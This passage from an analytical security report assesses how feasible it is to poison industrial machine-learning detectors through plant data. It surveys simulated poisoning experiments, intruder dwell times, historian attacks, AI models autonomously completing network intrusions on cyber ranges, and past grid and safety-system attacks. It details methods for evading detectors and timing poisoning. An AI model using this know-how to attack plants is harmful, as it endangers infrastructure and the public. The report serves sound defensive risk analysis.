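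A test on a water treatment plant with the research centre iTrust also fell short of its goal, which was to damage a filter. Within eight seconds, the researchers raised the pressure across the filter from the usual 12 or 13 kilopascals to about 98, but according to its documentation, that was not enough to damage it.

The year and a half is only a rough guide to how long a real attack would take. It included learning an unfamiliar process and developing a method, which an experienced team would not have to repeat in full. But Krotofil could restart the simulation after every mistake and did not have to break into a network.

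Krotofil expected attacks this precise to remain limited to state-sponsored groups and critical targets. Other attackers would be more likely to look for an "easy button", a simple action with a predictable result. Green and colleagues similarly expected attackers to choose the easiest method available.

Krotofil mentions poisoning a historian as a way to hide a direct attack from the people and software that use the historian's data. False records can do this without changing any model.

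### Poisoning a plant that reacts

In the SWaT experiments, researchers added false readings to recorded data, so the other readings could not change in response. In a running plant, the controllers respond to a false reading by changing the process, which changes the other readings.

Kravchik and colleagues studied this effect in 2022 on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controls can adjust. The version they used has 20 controllers. The plant shuts down if certain pressures, temperatures or liquid levels pass their safety limits. The simulated attacker knew the whole system but could falsify the readings of only one sensor. The attacker aimed to force a shutdown in a different part of the plant from that sensor, after the false readings had ended.

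Such an attack was hard to find even without poisoning. The controllers absorbed small and medium falsifications, while large ones tripped the safety limits immediately. After an extensive search, the researchers found four attacks that worked, lasting from 1.9 to 3 hours.

One of them falsely raised the reading for liquid flow out of a vessel called the separator. The controller partly closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the false reading stopped, the measured flow was far below the expected level, so the controller opened the valve. The resulting surge overfilled the next vessel, and the plant shut down.

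The outcome also depended on the state of the rest of the plant, so the same falsification could cause a shutdown at one moment and fail a few hours later.

Poisoning added two more problems. Each poisoning sample was a weaker version of the planned attack, so it disturbed the process in a similar way. Related readings changed abruptly, and the detector flagged samples that would have passed if the attacker had predicted those changes correctly. The disturbances also left the plant more fragile. In one test, after four poisoning samples, it shut down more often and in response to smaller falsifications. A campaign could therefore shut the plant down before the attacker had finished poisoning the detector.

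The researchers dealt with these problems by training two further models for each attack:

- **A model of the plant's reaction.** This was a neural network that predicted how the other readings would respond to a false one. Its training data came from simulated runs with falsifications similar to the planned attack.
- **A model of shutdowns.** This estimated whether a given falsification would shut the plant down at that moment. The researchers used it to time both the poisoning and the final attack.

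They also left time between samples for the plant to recover. With these additions, all four attacks succeeded.

| False reading | Length of attack | Simulated cases for the shutdown model | Poisoning samples | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of one raw material, raised | 3 hours | 19,537 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Flow out of the separator, raised | 2.9 hours | 518 | 5 | 349 | Only just before the shutdown |
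| Flow out of the separator, lowered | 2 hours | 966 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Flow out of the separator, fixed at one value | 1.9 hours | 5,035 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The shutdown model was very accurate for three of the attacks, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 1, but scored 0.75 for the fourth. The researchers typically allowed a poisoning sample if the model's predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%. A limit that high makes sense in a simulation that anyone can restart, but it would be reckless in a plant where one unexpected shutdown could start an investigation.

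The poisoning was harder than the small number of samples may suggest, because most of the effort went into searching for workable attacks and simulating thousands of cases for the two models. For each attack, the detector monitored only three or four of the plant's 53 signals, so the attacker had to predict only two or three besides the falsified one. In earlier work on SWaT, giving a detector two more related sensors stopped several attacks.

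Poisoning did help the attacker here. In the illustrated example, the unpoisoned detector raised an alert at the start of the attack, which would have given operators hours to respond, while the poisoned detector raised none until just before the shutdown. But if nobody had intervened, the false readings would have caused a shutdown even without poisoning. All four cases also ended in a safety shutdown, which stops production but is meant to prevent physical damage. An attacker who only wanted to stop production, and didn't mind the staff knowing why, could have used one of the large falsifications that tripped the safety limits immediately.

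### What a real intruder would lack

Kravchik and colleagues used a simulation partly because they needed hundreds or thousands of experiments, which would have been expensive and possibly dangerous on real equipment. An intruder in a working plant would face the same difficulty. At one trial a day, even their smallest set of 518 simulated cases would take 17 months, and some of the trials would shut the plant down.

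An intruder could instead try to build a model from stolen historian data. The main problem is that these records mostly describe normal operation. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) assessed whether an intruder could in practice use published methods for hiding attacks from detectors. Several methods required recordings of the plant under attack, which the researchers considered unrealistic because collecting them would set off the detector. They also doubted that a model trained on normal data could accurately predict how a plant behaves outside its normal range.

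That discussion was about evasion, but a poisoner needs much of the same information. A plant's data historian might contain records of some past faults and shutdowns, which would help. It is unlikely to contain a record of how the plant responds to the particular falsification the intruder plans.

A stolen engineering simulation of the plant would probably be more useful to an attacker than years of records. The attacker could rehearse on it, as long as it stayed accurate when the process left its normal range. The attacker could also treat the early poisoning samples as tests and learn from the plant's response, but each wrong prediction could then raise an alert.

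An intruder who changes archived data avoids part of this problem, because the poisoning itself requires no model of how the plant reacts. The false values must still agree with the other columns and with any other copies of the data, and Erba and colleagues warn that changing past values in a historian makes the database inconsistent. The intruder also needs to understand the live process later, either to carry out a physical attack after poisoning a detector or to know what a poisoned controller's wrong commands will do.

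Information about the model may be the hardest to find in the plant. None of the sources that Green and colleagues examined is meant to record a retraining schedule or the checks on training data. A historian's configuration might suggest which readings a model uses, but the plant's data analysts or an outside vendor are more likely to have the remaining details. An intruder may therefore have to break into a second organisation. The tests on unfamiliar detectors showed that poisoning is less reliable without those details.

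A replay attack is an easier way to get past a detector. The intruder records normal readings and feeds them back to the detector during the real attack. According to Erba and colleagues, this requires the ability to intercept and falsify the traffic but no knowledge of the detector. They also found that replaying network messages could cause errors and unexpected patterns in the data. The intruder has to control all the readings that would reveal the attack, whereas the attacker in the Tennessee Eastman experiments controlled only one sensor. Poisoning would suit an intruder who understands the plant very well but can reach only a small part of it. That combination is unusual, because learning so much about a plant normally requires wide access to it.

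### Would crude poisoning be enough?

An intruder who only wanted to make a model worse might not need most of this knowledge. The contaminated-archive tests by Ozbek and colleagues give this some support, since a small number of recorded attacks halved the best detector's score. But a real intruder would rarely have such recordings, and random noise, which anyone could add, had little effect.

Even if crude poisoning weakened a detector, the intruder would gain little. The detector would miss more attacks in general, but without a copy to test, the intruder could not be sure that it would miss the planned one. If the new model raised many false alarms, engineers could go back to the old one.

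Weakening a detector is useful mainly for attacks slow enough for an alert to make a difference. Krotofil notes that if high pressure destroyed a filter instantly, operators would have almost no time to react, so the attacker might not need to hide anything.

Crude poisoning is more promising against an optimiser or a maintenance model, where any error might cost money. Krotofil argues that degrading a process is easier than damaging it and therefore poses a higher risk. However, Krotofil chose the manipulations that caused the vinyl acetate losses after extensive testing, and some of the others increased production. Random errors in a model's advice could likewise have no effect, or even help. Operators may also reject advice that looks odd. If an optimiser keeps making bad recommendations within the plant's normal limits, operators can switch it off, and the plant loses only the savings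 it used to provide.

An intruder with access to the controls could cause losses similar to those from crude poisoning by changing a set point slightly, without waiting for the next retraining. The main attraction of crude poisoning would then be that engineers might blame the model rather than an intruder. That could matter to someone who wanted to cause small losses for a long time, but an intruder who didn't understand the process couldn't predict their size.

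### What AI changes

The description so far assumes that people must do the breaking in, the reading and the experimenting. AI models can now do much of the breaking in by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the task, which would take a person about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology. It got stuck in the office-IT sections, so the institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily reflect poor skill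 with industrial systems. A newer version of the model later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

By December, two OpenAI models could reliably break into a much better defended network. This range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

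The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, so the result mainly shows that an intruder could reach the engineers' computers, and any plant data stored on the office side, much more cheaply than before.

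Easier access helps both saboteurs and poisoners. AI would probably also shorten the work that follows, such as interpreting an uncommented PLC program, decoding screen files and matching tags to equipment, because these tasks largely involve reading code and documents. AI agents could also run thousands of experiments on a stolen or reconstructed simulation, including the kind of search that Krotofil found laborious.

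Poisoning requires more knowledge than direct attack, so easier access to knowledge arguably helps poisoners more. An AI agent could also monitor a poisoning campaign for months at little cost. Skilled groups that once lacked the specialists for such an attack might now be able to attempt it.

But easier access to expertise doesn't make a plant retrain its models sooner, let an intruder make larger changes at a time without triggering a detector, or provide measurements of how the plant behaves under conditions that nobody has recorded. The same expertise also helps with direct attack, which involves no comparable wait. Easier access to expertise therefore probably favours direct attack for an intruder who could do either. That could change if plants became much better at stopping direct attacks but left their training data poorly protected.

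Slow poisoning also depends on staying unnoticed, and the evidence that AI is improving at this is weaker. The institute said in April that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evasion it rose only from 51% to 52%, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evasion in these tests probably means avoiding security software, which is different from making false process data look normal for months. No published range result directly measures the ability to falsify process data in this way.

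## How long intruders stay and what they do with historians

Slow poisoning works only if the intruder keeps access until it is finished. Causing a large shift in the simple detector described earlier took between three months and 19 years. Intruders have stayed in utilities' networks for many months, and in some for years. But in most published accounts the intruders were in office networks, and the accounts do not show that they could change the records a model learns from.

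The dwell time is the period from the break-in until somebody finds the intruder or the intruder leaves.

### Nine months in a small utility

SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reported that intruders had spent more than 300 days in the network of a public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of around 10,000 residents. The intruders belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese government in 2023. China denies hacking US infrastructure.

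The 300-day figure came from Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, and the published dates don't quite support it. The intruders gained access in February 2023 and were discovered just before Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November, so they had been there for 267 to 294 days. Dragos (2025) gives no number of days in its case study. The total may still have passed 300, because the intruders kept their access after they were discovered. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*, the FBI told the utility's general manager about the breach that November, and investigators then watched the intruders with the manager's permission.

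It is also unclear how close the intruders came to the plant's equipment. Dragos found them moving between computers "close to the utility's OT", and CBS News reported that they had not gained operational control. This matches what governments found elsewhere. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory with US agencies, confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to move into OT later. The Littleton intrusion is good evidence that an intruder can stay inside a utility for nine months, but weaker evidence that one can stay that long in its OT.

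The intruders avoided attention by using stolen login details to pose as a legitimate employee instead of installing malware. Tim Haugh, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told CBS News that the group tries to lie dormant once inside and doesn't spend time collecting intelligence. But Dragos told SecurityWeek that the Littleton intruders were after OT operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid. Copying such files is still harder to notice than poisoning, which requires the intruder to keep changing data that the plant uses. The dwell time of a dormant intruder therefore probably overstates how long a poisoner could go undetected.

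The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI, which said it was one of 200 victims. An investigation that begins at one company can expose intruders at many others, so a group that used similar methods to poison data at several plants could be discovered at all of them at once.

CBS News also reported that Chinese intruders had been in some American networks for at least five years. Intruders can stay this long, but such cases aren't good evidence that long stays are typical, because the longest ones attract the most attention.

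### The groups that study control loops

A control loop is the chain of sensor, controller and equipment that keeps a quantity such as a tank's level where the operators want it. Mapping a loop means finding out which devices belong to it and how a command produces a physical effect. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces the company's review of 2025, describes three groups that mapped control loops.

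KAMACITE scanned industrial devices in the United States between March and July 2025, looking at operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. Dragos found no evidence that the scanning led to a break-in, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). The campaign shows what interested the group, but not how long it could stay inside a plant.

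VOLTZITE, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, got further. It used engineers' workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what makes processes stop. AZURITE also targeted engineers' workstations. Particle News' *Dragos report finds ransomware surge and new OT threat groups* lists network diagrams, alarm data, PLC configurations and operator-screen files among the data AZURITE stole.

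The files AZURITE stole would probably be useful to a poisoner as well as a saboteur, although Dragos describes them as useful only for disrupting operations. Green and colleagues found that an attacker needs this kind of file to understand a process at all, and a poisoner needs that understanding as much as a saboteur does. VOLTZITE's interest in shutdowns is also ambiguous, because the same knowledge could help a saboteur stop the plant or help a poisoner avoid stopping it by accident. However, the reported thefts do not include models, training data or retraining schedules, which a poisoner would want but a saboteur would not need.

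These groups are patient. PYROXENE, another group in the Dragos review, runs campaigns lasting several years in which its members pose as recruiters to approach operations staff. But it has also sought immediate damage, using destructive software against Israeli targets in June 2025. A group may also get its access from somebody else. Dragos watched a group it calls SYLVANITE break into organisations and hand the access to VOLTZITE. A poisoner could save time this way, but would still have to wait for the plant to retrain its model.

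### How quickly plants notice

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveys industrial security staff every year. In its 2026 survey, 34% of the 696 respondents had experienced an OT incident in the past year, up from 22% in 2025. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations caught 41% of the incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half previously, and describes this as the first slowdown since SANS began tracking detection.

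The slowdown may have begun a year earlier, judging by SANS's own numbers. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reported that organisations caught 49% of incidents within a day. For 2024, SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* (2024) gave roughly 60%, but that was the share of respondents who could detect a compromise within a day. The share of incidents actually caught that quickly may have been different.

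The quick detection of many incidents is weak evidence that slow poisoning would be caught quickly. The surveys include malicious code, mistakes by insiders, and ransomware, which victims notice when they receive a demand for payment. The incidents that took longest to find are more relevant. Christopher published the full distribution of detection times for 2025, which we can use to estimate the chance of discovering an intruder who has already gone undetected for a given time.

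| Time since the break-in | Incidents found in this period | Incidents still hidden at its start | Implied chance of discovery per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 71% | 88% | 81% |
| 1–3 months | 8% | 17% | 27% |
| 4–6 months | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 7–12 months | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| A year or more | 4% | 4% | – |

The remaining incidents had unknown detection times. In the second row, for example, 17% of incidents were still hidden at the start, and organisations found 8 of those 17 percentage points over the next two months. That is equivalent to finding about 27% of the hidden incidents each month. The later estimates are very rough because only about 73 respondents reported an incident, so the 6% still hidden after half a year represents about four organisations.

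Even so, the falling rate makes sense, because defenders catch careless and noisy intruders early, and those who remain are better at hiding or have chosen plants with weaker monitoring. Of the intruders who lasted three months, about four in nine lasted a year or more. The survey also leaves out intruders who have never been found, so the true chances of discovery are lower than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

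Other reports also suggest that some intruders stay a long time. *While OT security is maturing, risk is not slowing down* (Springer, 2026) says that stays of weeks or months had become more common in a survey of over 700 OT professionals by Fortinet, the security vendor that employs Springer. Springer also warned that "no detected intrusions" can mislead where a plant has little visibility into its own network. Ransomware intrusions in Dragos's 2025 data lasted 42 days on average, according to Particle News. That could cover one monthly retraining of a model, but not the 90 days that a shift of 3*r* needed with a 30-day window.

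Estimates of how many plants could notice an intruder vary by source. Dragos estimated that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring, but found adequate monitoring in 46% of its own assessments. In the 2025 SANS survey, 49% of respondents had detection tools designed for OT. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, a year later, only 13% claimed full visibility of an attack from the first break-in to its effect on the plant. Organisations that hire a security company or answer a security survey probably monitor more than the average plant, which would explain much of the gap. Dragos also benefits commercially if plants believe that monitoring is rare, and it doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached the worldwide estimate.

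In plants that do monitor their networks, coverage drops sharply at the lower Purdue levels, where the sensors and controllers are, according to Dragos's (2025) summary of the SANS results. Network monitoring might not reveal poisoning anyway. It can show that an unfamiliar computer has connected to the historian, but a false tank level sent over a familiar connection looks like any other reading. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests (authorised break-ins), the testers misused tools already on the network without triggering an alert.

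### How patience and access compound

A small monthly risk adds up over a long campaign. Suppose that the intruder faces the same chance *h* of discovery every month. The chance of getting through one month is 1 − *h*, and the chance of lasting *T* months is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

The rates below are illustrative. The 20-month and three-year columns match two of the times a 3*r* shift took in the tank example, and the three-month column matches the time it took with a 30-day training window.

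| Monthly chance of discovery | Lasts 3 months | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 20 months | Lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 78% | 67% | 48% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | 1% | 0.03% |

At a 5% monthly risk, an intruder has a slightly better than even chance of lasting a year, but only about one chance in six of lasting three. The 19-year campaign against a detector that keeps all its records would succeed about once in 120,000 attempts. The training window therefore affects the intruder's chances as strongly as the quality of the plant's security. Poisoning a detector with a 30-day window at a fairly watchful plant, where the risk is 10% a month, would be more likely to succeed than poisoning one that takes three years at a lax plant, where the risk is 2% a month.

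The formula also helps interpret the five-year stays. If 200 intruders each faced a 5% monthly risk of losing access, about nine would still be in place after five years. An investigator who found those nine might conclude that the victims had almost no chance of noticing, even though nearly half of the original 200 had lost access in the first year.

A constant rate is a simplification, since the SANS figures suggest that the risk of detection starts high and then falls. An intruder who had spent several quiet months studying the plant could expect a lower risk than a newcomer. But poisoning the data would probably raise the risk again, because each false value gives the plant's operators another chance to notice something. If the risk is 2% a month for a dormant intruder and 5% a month for one who is poisoning data, their chances of lasting three years are 48% and 16%.

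Intruders can also lose access without anyone discovering them. A plant may replace a server, change its passwords or end a contract with the vendor whose connection the intruder was using. *h* should include these events, because they interrupt the poisoning as effectively as discovery does.

### What intruders have used historians for

MITRE's retired entry on historian compromise listed three uses of a historian for attackers: a route from the office network into the plant, a foothold in the control system, and a source of information about how the plant archives and analyses its data. Reported intrusions fit parts of this description. Ransomware has also targeted historian services to shut them down.

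Dragos links the historian's use as a route into the plant to the intrusion that led to Ukraine's 2016 blackout. In *MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*, a guide to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, Dragos pairs the historian entry with its own analysis of CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware used in that attack. That analysis is the primary report for this use of the historian, and it follows the intruders from breaching the control network to running the malware. In the guide, Dragos summarises their methods as standard intrusion techniques but doesn't explain what part the historian played. The pairing is therefore evidence that the historian served as a way in, but it gives no indication that anyone changed the stored records.

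For information gathering, the closest documented example involves the systems that supply historians with data. CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, examined the use of the malicious program Havex against a US factory. The factory used OPC, a family of standards through which historians and other software exchange data with control equipment, and Havex searched the network for connections that OT systems commonly use. The analysts identified 14 techniques in the attack and 48 traces that defenders could have observed, so even an intruder who only gathers information can leave many signs.

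Neither Havex nor the Littleton theft clearly involved copying a historian's archive. At Littleton the intruders wanted procedures and layouts, either of which would help an attacker choose a target sooner than years of tank-level readings would.

The best evidence of intruders singling out historians comes from ransomware. EKANS appeared in December 2019, and Dragos (2020) published the primary analysis. Before encrypting a computer's files, EKANS forcibly stopped any running program whose name was on a built-in list. Dragos first counted 64 names, including the server and client programs of one manufacturer's historian. An independent researcher later showed that the list was far longer and overlapped with the list in MegaCortex, an older ransomware program.

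Stopping a historian can leave operators unable to see parts of the process. But EKANS could do nothing else to the plant's software, and Dragos stressed that it could not send commands or manipulate the process. MITRE ATT&CK's *EKANS* (2021) records its use against energy, healthcare and car manufacturing, with significant disruption in some cases. The makers of EKANS wanted victims to notice the attack and pay, whereas a poisoner wants the historian to keep working normally.

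Criminals still reach historian servers. Help Net Security reports that ransomware in the 2025 cases often disrupted plants through the servers that ran historian and engineering functions, and that the victims classed these events as ordinary IT incidents.

The old entry now carries a deprecation warning that gives no reason. In September 2023 MITRE created a new page, MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), which treats the historian as an asset that attackers may target and links it to about 40 techniques. MITRE may have made the change because a historian is a target, and "compromise" could mean almost anything done to it.

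The linked techniques include collecting data, destroying data and stopping services. None is named for altering stored records, though some could contribute to it, such as intercepting traffic between devices and changing the values on their way to the database. A defender who used the page as a checklist would think about theft and loss of data, but might not check whether last year's readings still matched what the sensors had sent.

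### Reading a historian and changing what a model learns

Many people in a company need to read plant data, but few need to change it. An intruder who steals an analyst's login gets the analyst's permissions, which may be enough to copy years of readings and learn how the plant normally behaves, but not to change any values. To change them, the intruder needs an account that can write to the database, control of the server, or control of something that sends it data, such as a sensor or the software that collects the readings.

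An intruder who falsifies a historian's records may not change what a model learns, because a plant may have several historians. MITRE ATT&CK describes an arrangement in which lower-level historians collect data and pass it to one for the whole site. If an intruder falsifies only the site historian, the lower-level records remain correct. A model trained on those records is unaffected, and comparing the two sets would expose the change. False values that enter at the lower level are passed up to the site historian, so the two sets match. But if the data team has already exported its training file, changes to old records in either historian have no effect on the training data until the next export.

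If the intruder instead edits the exported file or a vendor's cloud copy, the relevant dwell time is the time spent on the analyst's computer or in the vendor's network, where security may be better or worse than at the plant. None of the OT monitoring or detection figures measure this dwell time.

Ransomware shows that crude write access to historians is not rare, since encrypting a historian's files changes them. The criminals had no reason to attempt the much harder task of editing the readings so that the database still works, the values still agree with one another and the model changes as the attacker intends.

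All this reduces the number of intruders who could poison a model. Suppose, again for illustration, that 54% of intruders last a year and a quarter of those gain the ability to change the right copy of the data. Then about 14% of intruders could poison the model, before allowing for mistakes about the process or the detector. Length of stay and access are related, because an intruder who stays longer has more chances to find a better account, but also more chances to make a mistake.

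### What the lack of known cases is worth

Dragos's announcement of its 2025 review, the commentary in SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) and MITRE's historian entries mention no case in which an outsider altered stored process data to mislead a model or an analyst. None of these sources was written to find such cases, so the lack of examples is fairly weak evidence that there are none. Insiders have falsified plant records, so people with the right access can do it.

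If some poisoning had taken place, it would probably have gone unreported. A skilfully poisoned model would seem merely to have drifted or been badly trained, so the plant would probably call a data analyst before a security company. Dragos reports that 82% of organisations lack clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should lead to a cyber investigation, and that 30% of its 2025 response cases began with operational problems that the plant's owners could not explain.

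Investigators may also lack evidence. After a break-in at a US utility in May 2025, responders had too little data from the neighbouring networks to tell whether the attackers had moved towards the OT, according to Help Net Security. Dragos's EKANS report describes an earlier ransomware case in which the victim's newest backup of its controller programs was about 18 months old. The responders found many unexpected changes in the programs and could not tell whether attackers had made them or operators had made them and forgotten to record them. A plant that can't tell who changed its controllers has little hope of finding out who changed a few thousand old tank levels.

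No survey cited by SANS or Dragos measures how many plants check stored readings against an independent copy. The 2025 SANS survey counted "data loss or modification" as a single category of incident, so its results can't distinguish a plant that discovered tampering from one that lost files.

The lack of reported poisoning would also mean little if there had been few models worth poisoning. That was probably true for most of the period of the best-known industrial attacks, but it is becoming less true. Muncaster reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, and real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment. Some of these tools monitor network traffic rather than the physical process, so the figure overstates how common process models are.

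If *N* successful poisoning campaigns had occurred, each with an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be (1 − *d*)^*N*. With *d* at 10%, which is only a guess, that chance is 90% for one campaign, 35% for ten and 4% for 30. The lack of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence against dozens of successful campaigns, but almost none against one or two. If *d* were 1%, even a hundred campaigns would have more than a one-in-three chance of all remaining unknown.

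Known intruders' tools and choices are better evidence because they show what people with access wanted to do. Dragos' *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025) lists Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, CRASHOVERRIDE and TRISIS as the malware clearly built for industrial systems up to 2020, and discusses EKANS as a borderline case. None of these is known to have been built to falsify a model's training data. More recent attackers have also targeted equipment directly. In July 2026, intruders tried to seize the controllers of pumps and valves in at least 30 Minnesota water systems and ignored the utilities' office computers, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* (2026).

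This evidence is also biased, because investigators recover tools mainly after something breaks or somebody raises an alarm, and most of the malware on the list predates the wider use of learned models in plants. An intruder who edited records through a stolen account might not need special malware, just as the Littleton intruders did not. The absence of a poisoning tool is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of attack than it would be against one that requires such a tool.

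The choices of the patient groups are harder to dismiss. Volt Typhoon had months to do something subtle at Littleton, but the accounts describe it copying files and waiting. The SANS Institute, commenting on the 2025 cases, wrote that attackers often form their intent months before they act, so some of these groups may not yet have shown what they plan to do. But a group saving its access for a crisis has a strong reason to leave the data alone, because it could lose that access if an engineer noticed a change.

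## What direct attacks on control and safety systems have taken and achieved

Some intruders in industrial networks have used their access to cut off power, heat or water. These direct attacks usually took effect within minutes, and most victims restored service within hours or days. Preparation ranged from finding a weak password to spending almost a year inside a plant's networks. The most skilled attempts targeted equipment that protects a process from damage, and they achieved much less than the attackers seem to have intended.

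### Three attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at dozens of Ukrainian substations. About 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors lost power. US prosecutors later charged members of Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, over this attack and another a year later.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) estimated that the intruders had been inside for six months or more. They entered the office networks through malicious email attachments, stole login details and used the distributors' remote connections to reach the control systems. On the day of the attack, they operated the breakers with the same software the staff used. They had to learn that software at three companies but needed little knowledge of how the grid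 behaves, because opening a breaker has a predictable result.

The attackers put much of their effort into slowing the recovery. They erased computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but restoring full remote control took months.

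The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Sandworm used CRASHOVERRIDE, malware that could send commands directly to substation equipment. The intruders had reached the control network partly through a historian, a server that stores process data. They cut power equal to about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. The blackout was smaller and shorter than the one the year before, although the malware was more advanced.

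In October 2022 Sandworm caused another outage, which the security company Mandiant described a year later. The group had been in the utility's network since June and may have had access to its supervisory system for up to three months. It used that system's own software to open breakers, and Mandiant estimated that it might have developed this part of the attack in two months. The outage coincided with missile strikes across Ukraine. Mandiant thought Sandworm might have been ready about three weeks earlier and waited for the right moment.

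An intruder who can operate breakers can choose the day of the blackout. Slow poisoning gives the attacker much less control over timing, because the effect depends on when the plant retrains its model and how quickly the false data change it.

### The attack on a safety system

The Triton intruders needed much more specialised knowledge. In 2017 they reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to change the code in its controllers, using malware that Dragos calls TRISIS. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, traced the work to a Russian state research institute, and US prosecutors charged one of the institute's employees in 2022.

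FireEye found that the intruders had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the engineering workstation for the safety instrumented system. They had also worked out how to communicate with the system's controllers and alter their memory, although the manufacturer had not publicly documented how to do either.

The SIS shut down part of the plant in June 2017, and staff blamed a mechanical fault. It tripped again in August, and investigators then found the malware. The controllers run the same code on redundant processors and compare the results. When a check failed, they brought the process to a safe state, as designed. According to press accounts, the second stoppage lasted about a week.

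FireEye argued that the intruders wanted more than a shutdown. Once they had access, they could have stopped the plant with a simple command, but they repeatedly tried to install working code. Working code could have left the safety system appearing to work normally but unable to respond to dangerous pressure or temperature.

### Slowik's argument about protection

Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the 2016 blackout was only the opening move of a more destructive plan. The malware included a component for disabling protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. A blackout alone didn't require it. Slowik reconstructed the plan as follows:

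1. Open the breakers and cause a blackout.
2. Erase the control computers, so that operators can't see the state of the substation.
3. Disable the protective relays while the operators hurry to reconnect the lines by hand.

The operators would then have reconnected equipment that had lost its protection, and a surge or fault could have damaged it. Replacing a large transformer can take many months.

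The third step failed because a programming error kept the malware's messages from reaching the relays. Even without the error, the attack would have caused damage only if a dangerous current had occurred after the operators reconnected the lines. Slowik inferred the plan mainly from the malware and the order of events, and the attackers might have wanted only to make recovery harder. But his explanation accounts for why the malware had a relay component and why that component was used after the blackout, which a plan for a brief outage does not.

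*Stuxnet to CRASHOVERRIDE to TRISIS* (Slowik, 2019) places both attacks in a series that began with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. These attacks undermined the integrity of a process, meaning operators' ability to trust that it and its protections would behave as designed. On this view, the Triton intruders were preparing to cause physical damage when they reached the SIS. They got closer to doing so than the 2016 attackers, because they managed to alter the equipment they were targeting. However, they set off a plant shutdown before they had a reliable way to disable the plant's protection, and they would still have had to push the process into a dangerous state.

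Of these direct attacks, this comes closest to poisoning a detector, because in both cases the attacker creates a hidden weakness and exploits it later. But disabling an SIS removes a device that would have stopped the process, whereas misleading a detector removes only a warning. If Slowik is right, two well-resourced groups that wanted a hidden weakness targeted the protection itself.

### Heating, a dam and Polish energy sites

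Other attackers caused physical effects with much less engineering. In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, lost their heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos found that the attackers had used FrostyGoop, malware that sends commands to heating controllers over a common industrial protocol. The controllers then gave inaccurate measurements, which disrupted the heating immediately, without the attackers having to poison a model's training data.

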